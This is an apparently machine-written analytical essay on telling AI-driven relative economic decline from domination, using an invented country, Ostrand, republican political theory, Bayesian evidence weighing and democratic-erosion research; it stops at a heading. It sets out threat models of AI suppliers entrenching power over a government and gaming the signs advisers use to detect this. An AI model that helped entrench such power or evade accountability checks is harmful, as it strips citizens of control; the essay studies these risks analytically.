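# Choosing remedies for AI-driven power shifts when inequality may be mistaken for domination

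## What separates relative decline from domination

Artificial intelligence (AI) may leave most people with a smaller share of their country's income and less say in its affairs, but either loss can happen without the other. In relative decline, people fall behind the owners of AI but can still defend themselves through the vote, the courts and the tax system. Under domination, they depend on a few companies or officials whom nobody can check. The early signs are similar, so whoever chooses a remedy must do so without being sure which problem they face. They may mistake relative decline for domination (a false alarm) or the beginnings of domination for relative decline (a miss), and either mistake can lead to a useless or harmful measure.

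### One country, two versions

In Ostrand, an invented country, the share of national income that workers receive as pay (the labour share) falls from 60% to 45% within a few years. The other 55% goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and computing power. Three companies supply nearly all the AI that Ostrand's government, firms and newspapers rely on. Three is a plausible number, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

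In answerable Ostrand, citizens still have power over the three suppliers. Parliament can raise the tax on their profits, and the tax office can collect it. A bakery chain that loses its AI service overnight can sue, obtain the records in court and win the service back. The regulator's inspectors know what to look for in a data centre. Voters who tire of a government that is lenient with the suppliers can replace it, and policy will change.

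Captive Ostrand has the same laws. But the tax office calculates the suppliers' tax with the suppliers' own software, from figures it cannot verify. If the bakery chain sues, the supplier declines to produce the logs the court asks for. The inspectors have a right of entry, but they have nobody who could understand what they found. Voters do replace governments, but each new set of ministers learns that pensions, payroll and border control would stop if a supplier withdrew. Without anyone having threatened them, the ministers leave the suppliers alone.

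Wages, profits and the labour share are identical in both, so an economist using only the national accounts could not tell the two versions apart.

### Where the income figures come from

The fall from 60% to 45% comes from the most drastic of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios are for the United States in 2030 and were computed from a model of how AI takes over office and professional work. They are not predictions and have no assigned probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to one of the leading AI suppliers, published the paper.

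| Start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP, against the path without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income, same comparison | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, same comparison | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the United States in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of an economy that is a third larger, which is roughly 60% of the old one, so as a group they earn about what they would have without AI. The entire gain goes to capital, so workers' share shrinks without making them poorer as a group. Some workers do get poorer, though. Pay in office, sales, managerial and professional jobs ends up 11.5% below what it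 would have been without AI, and almost 18% of those workers are unemployed, while pay in all other jobs ends up about a third higher.

The mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand. When AI takes over a task outright, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, however small the saving. Some of it flows back, since the automated task becomes cheap and people spend relatively more on the work that humans still do. Scarce capital then pushes the other way, because its rental price rises. With the model's standard settings, and with no new tasks for people, the result is

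labour share = 1 − [0.40 + 0.60 × A × e^(−0.5g)] × e^(0.5r)

Here A is the fraction of workers' tasks that AI has taken over, g is the productivity gain on those tasks and r is the rise in the rental price of capital, both in logarithms. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it 60% of the time those tasks arise, and it works without a person in 90% of those uses, so A is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. With g at 0.8 and r at about 0.15, the labour share is about 0.45.

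Every entry in that formula is a quantity of work, a gain in productivity or a price. None of them shows whether the capital belongs to three firms or three million savers, or whether anyone can overrule the owners. The model assumes competitive markets throughout, so it cannot represent a supplier that could bring a ministry to a halt. Korinek and colleagues say they leave out political economy and the question of which institutions would spread the gains. Because the model covers income but not control, its 45% fits both Ostrands equally well.

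Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports other doubts from economists who commented on a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario more a thought experiment than a scenario, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress. Neither doubt matters much here, because Ostrand needs the fall in the labour share to be large, not likely.

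### The definitions

A group is in relative decline when its share of income or influence falls but it still has effective means to protect its interests. Domination means that someone has the power to interfere in people's lives and those people cannot control or contest that power.

Both definitions depend on contestability, the ability of affected people to learn of a decision, challenge it and get it reversed. The bakery chain in captive Ostrand learns that it has lost its service and can challenge the decision, but it cannot get the decision reversed, so the first two abilities help it little. Both versions of Ostrand have a good deal of power concentration, the gathering of economic, political, military or informational power in few hands. Power concentration is a matter of degree and may or may not amount to domination.

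The definition of domination draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a theory of freedom that goes back to Rome. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches it through two rival accounts of freedom. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only when something blocks the option they prefer. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, and concluded that every option must be open, including those nobody wants. Pettit adds that open options are not enough if someone else can close them at will, because the chooser then needs their permission. He calls this standby control. His classic case is the slave of a kindly master, who remains a slave even if years pass without an order or a blow. A milder modern case is an employee whom the employer can legally dismiss at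 will.

The same point applies to governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of an empire that holds unlimited authority over a colony but rarely uses it. The colonists revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom were the absence of interference, independence would have made them less free. Answerable Ostrand may well resemble the former colony, with a busy regulator, frequent lawsuits and tax inspections, while the suppliers in captive Ostrand interfere with nobody.

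Domination comes in degrees, and Pettit lists what they depend on. One factor is whether the power is lasting or a matter of passing luck. Another is whether its holder can remove an option, attach a penalty to it or mislead people about it. Misleading people is the ability to watch where three companies supply the tools of the press. A third factor is how difficult or dangerous it would be for the holder to interfere. This one is the most useful for Ostrand because an official could try to find out what would happen to a supplier that cut off a hostile newspaper tomorrow. The supplier would face a court order, a fine and perhaps a forced sale in answerable Ostrand, but no consequences in captive Ostrand.

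Some critics, including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, deny that any of this is new. They argue that non-domination is an obscure name for being secure against interference, so a kindly master is a problem only to the extent that the master may turn nasty. Republicans reply that a person can be safe from a benevolent master and still have a master, and that the remedy is to remove the master's power, not to improve the master's character. In Ostrand, the critics would ask how likely the suppliers are to interfere, which requires a forecast of how a few executives will behave. Pettit would ask who could stop the suppliers, which depends largely on contracts, laws and skills that exist today. Even someone who sides with the critics has reason to ask Pettit's question, if only because the answer affects the forecast.

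Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to bring a power under control. The procedural reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Frank Lovett, holds that effective and commonly known rules are enough. On the democratic reading, the people affected must hold the control, directly or indirectly. Suppose the three suppliers adopted a strict public charter that bound them reliably but that no Ostrander could amend. The charter would satisfy the procedural reading but not the democratic one. The definition of domination above, with its phrase "control or contest", follows the democratic reading, because people who can read a rule but never challenge it still live under terms set by someone else.

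People can hand over decisions without being dominated. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she begs. Bob does not dominate her by refusing tonight, because she set the terms and can end the arrangement tomorrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction for whole societies, in which delegation to AI is not yet disempowerment so long as people keep effective decision rights, possible replacements and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Answerable Ostrand may use as much AI as captive Ostrand does, but it has kept the means to take decisions back.

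### Equality as a relation

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) developed a related idea while arguing with fellow egalitarians, many of whom treated equality as a pattern of distribution, in which two people are equal if they have equal amounts of income, resources or opportunities. She proposed a relational view, in which people are equal when each owes the others a justification for what they do and nobody lives at the mercy of another's will. An egalitarian who looks only at the distribution of income has to rate both Ostrands the same. On the relational view they differ greatly, and captive Ostrand would remain a society of unequals even if its labour share returned to 60%.

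Pettit aligns his theory with Anderson's view. He writes that free people may differ in wealth, and that some will travel by private aeroplane, but that this alone gives nobody else reason for fear or deference. His rule of thumb is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

Pettit thinks that a high level of redistribution is probably necessary if everyone is to pass the test. Anderson wants everyone to have enough to avoid oppression, and warns that very unequal property can leave some adults in abject dependence on others. Someone who cannot pay for food will accept almost any employer's terms. A fall in income can therefore move people from relative decline into domination even when the constitution has not changed, and in the extreme scenario this would happen to office workers first. Wealth at the top may also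 turn into political power, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### A definition with a later threshold

Stead and Hobbs, writing from an AI policy perspective, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against resistance. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three components. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great power, whether economic, political, military or over what people believe. Second, the holders use that power to severely disempower a majority. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

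Stead and Hobbs differ from Pettit on the middle component. They write that for AI-derived power to do harm, it must "actually be exercised" in a way that disempowers others. Pettit thinks power can dominate without being exercised, as when a doorkeeper who could close the doors leaves them all open.

In a hypothetical timeline for Ostrand, Pettit's test identifies domination three years before the first act of interference and six years before the shift in power becomes irreversible. Suppose that in the first year the government moves its payroll, tax and border systems to the three suppliers, on contracts that give it no right to inspect and no workable way to leave. The service is excellent, but the suppliers can now interfere in every Ostrander's life with impunity, which already counts as domination on Pettit's test. On the definition by Stead and Hobbs, the suppliers have acquired power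 but have not yet disempowered anyone. Disempowerment begins in the fourth year, when a supplier degrades its service to a newspaper that campaigns for a windfall tax, and other papers take note. In the seventh year parliament tries to cancel the contracts and finds that no one is left who could run the systems. The suppliers' power is now entrenched, because the people who lose from it can no longer reverse it.

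A looser reading of "exercised" would narrow the gap. The ministers of captive Ostrand leave the suppliers alone without being prompted, which is what the suppliers want. If such obedience in advance counts as an exercise of power, Stead and Hobbs would raise the alarm well before the fourth year, but they would still miss a power that nobody has yet noticed or obeyed.

Pettit's test gives an early warning, but it picks out the employer who can dismiss workers at will and the husband whom law or custom places over his wife, along with the three suppliers, and it does not by itself rank these cases. Stead and Hobbs wanted a narrower test to find the few scenarios that threaten lasting disempowerment on a global scale, so that scarce effort goes there first. A high threshold is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor signal for action, because a government that waits for all three components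 will by definition be too late. Stead and Hobbs offer the components partly as points at which to intervene, and the first is the one that resembles Pettit's standby control.

How long a remedy can wait depends on how quickly power can become entrenched, and AI may differ from earlier sources of power in this respect. Rulers and company heads have always needed officials, soldiers, managers and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs list the loss of that need among the ways power becomes entrenched, along with dependence on systems that have no substitute.

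### Hard cases

Suppose the three suppliers merge into a generous monopolist that keeps prices low, serves its critics as well as its friends and pays for hospitals. Nothing in the second component of the Stead and Hobbs definition applies, and customers would say in a survey that they were content. For Pettit, whether the company dominates Ostranders depends on whether its power can be checked, which its generosity hides. If a regulator can inspect the company, a court can bind it and parliament can break it up, it is powerful but does not dominate Ostranders. If none of these institutions can do so, it dominates Ostranders however well it treats them. A greedy monopolist within reach of the law therefore dominates them less than a generous one beyond it, even if the greedy one overcharges everyone and drives the labour share down further. This result looks odd but is right, and people may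 still be better off for a time under the generous company, because non-domination is one good among several.

For the opposite case, imagine that 5% of Ostranders own most of the country's capital and spend heavily on campaigns against a wealth tax, but lose three elections in a row. The tax passes and the tax office collects it. By either test, this is relative decline for the other 95%. Their share of income is small, but they have shown that they can secure an outcome over the resistance of the rich, which is nearly word for word how Stead and Hobbs define power.

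This verdict needs two qualifications. First, the minority must have lost on something it cared about. A defeat on the taxation or control of its own assets is good evidence, but defeats on parking rules or school holidays would prove nothing. Second, election results are evidence about only one relation. The same people may lose every national vote and still dominate individual Ostranders who dare not cross their employer, landlord or creditor. Pettit calls such domination structural when poverty, law or custom more or less guarantees that one side of the relationship will be at the mercy of the other.

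The hardest case comes from Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She imagines a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so they pick people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job. Candidates compete over what the state will hand out, the most generous one wins, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public reads and believes.

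This country is doing well by any measure of living standards. Its voters control the size of the handout, but only for as long as the people who decide everything else find it convenient to pay. Under Pettit's test, the voters are clearly dominated. Their contentment doesn't change this, for the reason Berlin gave about the prisoner. Their acceptance of the bargain doesn't change it either, because Anderson treats contracts in which people irrevocably sign away their basic freedoms as void, whatever the price.

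Stead and Hobbs would also find their first two components in Hadshar's picture: AI has concentrated power in a few people, and they have used it to make the vote largely meaningless. It is less clear whether their power is entrenched, or whether voters could take back what they had let go if they changed their minds. Hadshar thinks most people's leverage rests on labour that others need and cannot seize from them, and in this country that leverage is gone. She also allows that AI tools might help a majority coordinate faster than ever, which would make it easier to regain power. If the companies that gain from the arrangement also help pick the candidates and shape the news, entrenchment seems more likely.

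### Income remedies and control remedies

The handout election works as an income policy because money reaches everyone, but it doesn't change anyone's power to decide anything. Measures against the effects of AI therefore need to be sorted by what they change. Income remedies, such as transfers and taxes, change who receives money, while control remedies change who can decide, inspect, refuse or overrule. Examples of control remedies include a right to audit a supplier's systems and a court's power to restore a customer's service.

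Anderson argues that remedies should match the type of injustice. "Private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression," she writes. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in their extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep the incomes of office and professional workers where they would have been without AI, and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. In answerable Ostrand, a transfer on that scale would deal with most of what has gone wrong. In captive Ostrand, the suppliers could readily agree to it, since every minister would remain as dependent on them as before. An audit right might begin to reduce that dependence, but in answerable Ostrand it would leave the labour share at 45%.

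Some measures address both relative decline and domination. A worker with savings can turn down a bad employer, so money sometimes gives people the power to refuse. It does so only if the payment is secure, which is one reason some republicans favour an unconditional basic income over aid that officials grant case by case. Control remedies have their own problem, which Pettit puts as the old question of who guards the guardians. A state strong enough to protect Ostranders from the three suppliers is probably strong enough to dominate them itself.

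## How well evidence can tell the two apart

An observation helps distinguish relative decline from domination only if it is much more common in one than in the other. A falling labour share fits both versions of Ostrand, so it is weak evidence. A law that parliament has passed but regulators cannot enforce is stronger evidence of domination, because such laws would be rare in the answerable version of Ostrand.

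### Two signs and a starting probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how large the difference can be. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose 100 countries have national accounts like Ostrand's. In 20 of them, a few AI suppliers dominate the population, as in captive Ostrand. The other 80 are answerable and have nothing worse than relative decline. An adviser sent to one of these countries at random should put the probability of domination at 20% before looking at any evidence there. Statisticians call this starting probability the prior.

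Suppose the labour share falls sharply in 90% of the 20 captive countries and 60% of the 80 answerable ones. That makes 18 captive countries and 48 answerable ones, so 27% of the countries with a sharp fall are captive. An adviser who sees a sharp fall should therefore raise the probability that the country is captive only slightly, from 20% to 27%, even though nearly every captive country has such a fall.

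Now suppose the adviser instead finds that parliament has passed a law to bind an AI supplier but regulators cannot enforce it. If this happens in 70% of the 20 captive countries and 10% of the 80 answerable ones, it happens in 14 captive countries and 8 answerable ones. The probability of domination is then 14 out of 22, or 64%.

The unenforceable law is much better evidence of domination than the falling labour share, even though it is less common in captive countries. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is a sign's frequency in captive countries divided by its frequency in answerable ones. This ratio is 1.5 for the labour share and 7 for the law. The prior odds of domination are 1 to 4. The falling labour share alone raises them to 1.5 to 4, while the unenforceable law alone raises them to 7 to 4.

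An adviser who sees both signs might multiply the two ratios, which gives odds of 10.5 to 4, or 72%. That is correct only if the signs are unrelated within each group of countries, and they may not be. A government that relies on payroll taxes loses revenue when the labour share falls, and its regulator may run short of inspectors for that reason alone. If all 8 of the answerable countries with an unenforceable law also had a falling labour share, the probability given both signs would be only 61%, slightly lower than with the unenforceable law alone.

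The result in the example is most sensitive to the 10% figure. Well-run countries also have laws that nobody enforces for a while, because the agency is new or an appeal is pending. If that were true of 30% of answerable countries instead of 10%, finding an unenforced law would raise the probability of domination to 37%, not 64%. The adviser therefore has to find out whether the regulators had the time, money and staff to enforce the law and still failed to do so.

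The prior matters just as much. An adviser who starts with a 5% probability that the suppliers dominate Ostrand ends at 27% after seeing the unenforceable law, while one who starts at 50% ends at 88%. Two advisers can therefore agree on every fact, and on how strongly each counts as evidence, and still disagree about whether the suppliers dominate Ostrand.

If the labour share had held steady, the probability of domination would have dropped to 6%, since only 2 captive countries and 32 answerable ones would have a steady share. With these numbers, a steady labour share is much stronger evidence against domination than a falling one is for it. That reassurance depends entirely on assuming that domination nearly always comes with a falling labour share.

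No register exists of countries dominated by AI suppliers, so nobody can look up how common such domination is. The closest substitute is research on how often economic inequality has led to political inequality.

### Whether policy follows the rich

The best-known study is Gilens and Page (2014), *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 policy proposals that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. They then used a single statistical model to compare the influence of middle-income citizens, citizens at the 90th percentile of income (a proxy for the economic elite) and organised interest groups. They found that the elite and business groups had substantial influence of their own, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

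Average Americans often got the policies they wanted, because the affluent wanted the same ones. The word "independent" matters because the dispute is about whether average Americans would have got those policies without that agreement. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) calls the possibility that they would not "democracy by coincidence". This is the right possibility to ask about for diagnosis, because people who get their way only while someone richer agrees with them are in the position of Pettit's chooser, whose options are open at another's pleasure. But Bashir disputes that the data can support the causal claim. When two groups want nearly the same things, few cases can show a researcher whom the government follows.

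*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of policy proposals. They disagreed on 185, and the rich got their way on 53% of those. Tossing a fair coin 185 times would often produce a split at least that uneven.

A more recent objection is about the arithmetic in an earlier analysis by Gilens, which used only proposals on which income groups differed. In an exchange published in Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, the political scientist Peter Enns argues that this restriction created a Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes in the combined data.

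Analyzing different kinds of bills together can hide the influence of the poor. In a hypothetical parliament, bills that the rich like more than the poor do pass 40% of the time when 20% of the poor support them, and 50% of the time when 40% do. Bills that the poor like more pass 35% of the time when 60% of the poor support them, and 45% of the time when 80% do. Within each group, a 20-point rise in support among the poor raises a bill's chance of passing by 10 points. But the best-fitting straight line through all four figures is flat, as if the poor had no influence.

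In this parliament the rich still have an advantage, since the bills they prefer pass more often than you would expect from the poor's support. Enns found something similar in the real data, and Gelman asked him whether this wasn't close to what everyone had taken Gilens to mean. Enns replied that lawmakers don't know the gap in support between income groups and could hardly be acting on it, so something else must explain the pattern. They also agreed that data on the 90th percentile, which is a comfortable professional household, cannot settle how much influence billionaires have.

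So the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence looks too strong, but the claim that the rich have more influence than others survives, without a settled explanation. Neither claim is quite what an adviser in Ostrand needs, because three AI suppliers resemble the business groups in the study by Gilens and Page more than its affluent voters. The replies that compare income groups neither strengthen nor weaken the study's finding about business groups.

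Research of this kind may also miss the worst cases. In his 2015 chapter *Power and Path Dependence*, Paul Pierson argues that his fellow political scientists often fail to detect unequal power because they look for it in open conflict, which is most likely when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A side that expects to lose does not fight, and its demands never reach the agenda. The stronger side can also turn its victories into rules and institutions, after which it no longer needs to win open conflicts. In captive Ostrand, ministers do not propose measures that the suppliers would resist, so a researcher who counted winners and losers among the bills that came to a vote might conclude that the suppliers had hardly any power.

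If, as Pierson argues, domination can exist without open conflict, then the absence of conflict is not evidence against it. But a theory that no observation could count against is of little use to an adviser. Advisers therefore need evidence other than conflict, such as who could leave a contract, who tried, and what happened next. In answerable Ostrand, the ministers could say what they would do if a supplier refused to pay its tax, and show the staff and fallback systems they would use.

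### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied the loss of the means to correct a government, which is different from influence over particular laws. They define democratic erosion as an elected leader weakening both the checks from voters and civil society and those from courts and the legislature. They count 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020, lasting nine years on average.

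They then used each country's Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 for full equality to 100, to predict whether its democracy was eroding in a given year. The predicted probability is 4% at Sweden's Gini of 26.4, 8.4% at the United States' 38.4, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. A model that also includes average income and the calendar year will, about four times in five, assign a higher probability to a country-year with erosion than to one without.

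Going from Swedish to American inequality therefore slightly more than doubles the odds of erosion. That makes inequality stronger evidence than the falling labour share in the invented example, but far weaker than the unenforceable law. Even at the American level, the modelled chance of erosion in a given year is below 10%.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a simple comparison between countries, because Rau and Stokes also compared each country with itself at other times. That removes the effect of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history, and the link with inequality remained. It also remained when they controlled for political polarisation, even though they think polarisation is one of the ways inequality causes erosion. They cannot remove the effect of anything that changes along with inequality, such as a financial crisis that both impoverishes workers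 and discredits the government. They think it unlikely that erosion causes the inequality.

Schechtl (2025) calls the earlier research inconclusive and compares the fifty American states, which share a federal constitution. Democracy scores fell in states where wealth inequality rose, and the association was strongest for the wealth share of the very richest. But the association also depended on which party was gaining seats in the state legislature, so the influence of wealth is hard to separate from party politics.

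For Ostrand, the main difficulty is that the people who take power in these studies are presidents and prime ministers, rather than the rich. They win office partly through resentment of inequality, and some of them then reduce it. Incomes became more equal in Bolivia under Evo Morales and in Ecuador under Rafael Correa, while both leaders eroded democracy. An adviser who looked only at income distribution would have thought both countries were improving.

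### Disagreement about the present

Rau and Stokes rely on expert ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, to identify democratic erosion. The reliability of such ratings is disputed. If specialists cannot agree on whether democracy is declining today, when elections and court rulings are on the public record, they are unlikely to find it easier to judge how much a ministry depends on a software supplier.

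Little and Meng (2024) started the debate in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* by using facts that need little interpretation instead of experts' judgements. Worldwide, ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Leaders reached the end of their permitted time in office 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to evade the limit in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail rose, while the number murdered for their work fell. Overall, these measures showed little evidence of a global decline over the past decade, whereas V-Dem's ratings showed a modest one.

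Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become harsher judges as they read more news about democratic decline, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that crude measures miss. Little and Meng think the first explains at least part of the gap, but they do not rule out the second.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), of the V-Dem team, defend its ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They point out that if experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. But 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 did neither. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and gloomier experts would presumably lower them. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any, and those who did showed no general tendency to become harsher. The team adds that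 a ruler can weaken the courts and the press for years before the country's score falls on most of Little and Meng's measures.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about democracy worldwide makes experts gloomier about their own countries. In an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, a random half answered a question about democracy in the world before rating the trend in their own country's democracy, and the other half answered it afterwards. On a scale from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better), the first half's average rating was 0.31 and the second half's was 0.35, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts also rated the trend in local restaurants, and there the averages were 0.63 and 0.71, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Thinking about world democracy first apparently made the experts gloomier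 about restaurants but had no measurable effect on their ratings of their own country's democracy.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The uncertainty range for the first result includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. An experiment that compares experts with one another also cannot detect a change in mood that has affected all of them over the past ten years. Little and Meng made a similar complaint about earlier tests in their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, and noted that nobody had disputed their central finding about elections. Anyone who believes in a widespread decline therefore has to explain why leaders who have weakened their opponents are not staying in power longer.

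*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) takes a middle position. It uses observable facts to predict what the expert indices should show, and finds a decline that starts later and is milder than some of those indices suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "democracy" covers, and more data will not settle that.

The experts also disagree about individual countries. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) compares three ratings of the United States. On a common scale from 0 to 100, V-Dem's rating fell by 18 points between 2024 and 2025, Freedom House's by 3 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's by 2. The labels differ even more. Freedom House still counts the United States as free and V-Dem calls it an electoral democracy, while the Center for Systemic Peace wrote in January 2025 that the country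 was no longer a democracy.

Part of the gap comes from what each organisation measures and when. V-Dem gives much weight to judicial and legislative checks on the president, and its ratings of those checks fell steeply. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* explains that V-Dem updates its election ratings only in years with a national election. The fall in 2025 therefore includes no change in those ratings. Ratings can also recover. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound*, the political scientists surveyed gave American democracy 67 points out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026. An adviser who relied on the April figure alone would have been too pessimistic about the next fifteen months.

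None of these indices was designed for a country like captive Ostrand. Its voters replace governments, its courts are honest and its officials don't harass journalists, so it would score very well on Little and Meng's measures. V-Dem's experts might notice a problem with the regulator, but most of the questions they answer are about what a government does to its citizens, and the government is one of the weaker parties in captive Ostrand.

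### Why the signs may change their meaning

Real countries can change from answerable to captive, unlike the 100 in the example, where 20 stayed captive and 80 stayed answerable. If inequality helps to bring about domination, as the work on democratic erosion suggests, the two diagnoses may be stages of one process rather than alternatives. Suppose 5% of the answerable countries become captive each year and none escape. After five years, 38 of the 100 are captive, so the adviser's prior should have risen from 20% to 38% even without new observations. Old evidence also loses value, because a supplier that obeyed a court order five years ago, when the ministry could still have managed without the supplier, might not obey one today.

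A country in relative decline is not necessarily on its way to being dominated. The yearly chance of that happening could be 5% or close to zero, and the research on elected strongmen gives no estimate of it for AI suppliers. But "relative decline so far" is a more accurate diagnosis than "relative decline", and it implies that the diagnosis should be checked again later.

AI could also break the link between wealth and power on which all the evidence so far depends. A dependable indicator has stopped working before, when the method of taking power changed. Old democracies were much safer than young ones when the usual threat was a military coup, but Rau and Stokes find no sign that age protects a democracy against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power.

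AI could give power to people who are not especially rich. A security chief might no longer need thousands of informers and clerks, any of whom could have refused an order. A supplier with thin profits might still be able to stop pension payments. Domination would then often occur without a fall in the labour share. If the share fell in only 50% of captive countries rather than 90%, the probability of domination given a steady share would be 24% rather than 6%. That is slightly above the prior, so the adviser could no longer use a steady share, previously the most reassuring evidence, to argue against domination.

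Cheap AI could also have the opposite effect, by giving a tax inspector, a small union or the bakery chain's lawyer expertise that only large companies can afford now. The owners of AI would then be richer than any earlier elite and easier to hold to account. Sharp falls in the labour share would be common in answerable countries, and would be even weaker evidence of domination than in the example. Nobody knows which effect will be larger, and both could occur in the same country at once, with inspectors gaining power relative to the suppliers while the security chief gains power relative to everyone else.

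People who would prefer a particular diagnosis can also shape the evidence. Knutsen and colleagues give an example from election fraud. Officials who invent results tend to choose numbers with a suspicious pattern of digits, and researchers learned to look for it. Once the researchers had published the method, officials could avoid the pattern, so not finding it became weaker evidence of an honest count. The V-Dem team argues that successful autocrats are those who avoid whatever is easy to document.

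The suppliers in captive Ostrand could do the same. If they learn that advisers look for unenforceable laws, they can let the regulator win some cases that matter little to them. Suppose this reduces the frequency of visibly unenforceable laws in captive countries from 70% to 20%. An adviser who finds that the laws work can then lower the probability of domination only from 20% to 18%, rather than to 8% as before. Although the suppliers have not misled anyone about a particular case, working laws are now almost no evidence against domination. This also harms honest suppliers in answerable countries, who can no longer prove their good conduct by pointing to laws that work.

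Other people gain from raising alarm. A ministry that wants emergency powers, or a rival that wants the three suppliers broken up, has reason to present every delay at the regulator as evidence that the suppliers have captured it. An adviser should ask who could have produced each piece of evidence, and whether they would have produced it both under domination and under inequality alone.

Handing the judgement to AI would not solve this problem. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports a test in which two language models rated countries on V-Dem's questions. They mostly agreed with the human experts, but where they differed, one was consistently too pessimistic and the other consistently too generous. In Ostrand, the diagnosis would depend partly on the choice of model, and all the models would come from the suppliers under examination.

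### Signs of contestability

The most useful signs are events in which someone challenges a supplier and the outcome is visible. Several of the V-Dem questions that Rau and Stokes use for governments can also be asked about suppliers, such as whether they obey the high court, whether the legislature investigates them in practice and whether journalists can criticise them without harassment. Any of these signs may be present even though the supplier dominates, which leads to a miss, or absent for an innocent reason, which leads to a false alarm.

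| Sign | Why its presence may mislead | Why its absence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A court orders a supplier to restore a customer's service, and the supplier obeys | Customers with large claims are afraid to sue | Suppliers rarely cut anyone off, so there is nothing to sue about |
| Inspectors find a serious fault that the supplier had not reported | The supplier has steered them away from something worse | There was no serious fault to find |
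| Parliament demands a supplier's internal records and gets them | The records are complete, but nobody in parliament can interpret them | Members have had no reason to ask |
| A ministry moves an essential system to another supplier | The new supplier rents its computing power from the old one | The old supplier is simply the best and cheapest |
| A newspaper campaigns against a supplier and keeps its AI service | Editors know which one subject to avoid | The suppliers have done little that deserves a campaign |

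## What each wrong diagnosis costs

Even an adviser who reads every sign correctly ends up with a probability of domination, such as 27% or 64%, and still has to choose a remedy. Whether 27% justifies drastic action depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a miss.

### The case for leaning towards domination

One common argument is that a government should act against domination well before it is sure of the diagnosis. It has three premises:

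- A miss may be permanent, because people who lose control over the suppliers of AI might never regain it.
- A false alarm can be undone, because a government that has broken up a harmless company can let the pieces merge again.
- Domination is not negligibly likely.

If all of this is true, it is safer to treat a shift in power as domination even when relative decline is the more likely explanation.

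*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons for the claim about permanence. Strikes and uprisings would be ineffective once AI did all economic and military work. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator died. And a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. These reasons apply to a much more extreme situation than captive Ostrand, where people still have jobs and other countries still exist. They show that a miss could become permanent, not that it would.

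### A threshold from medicine

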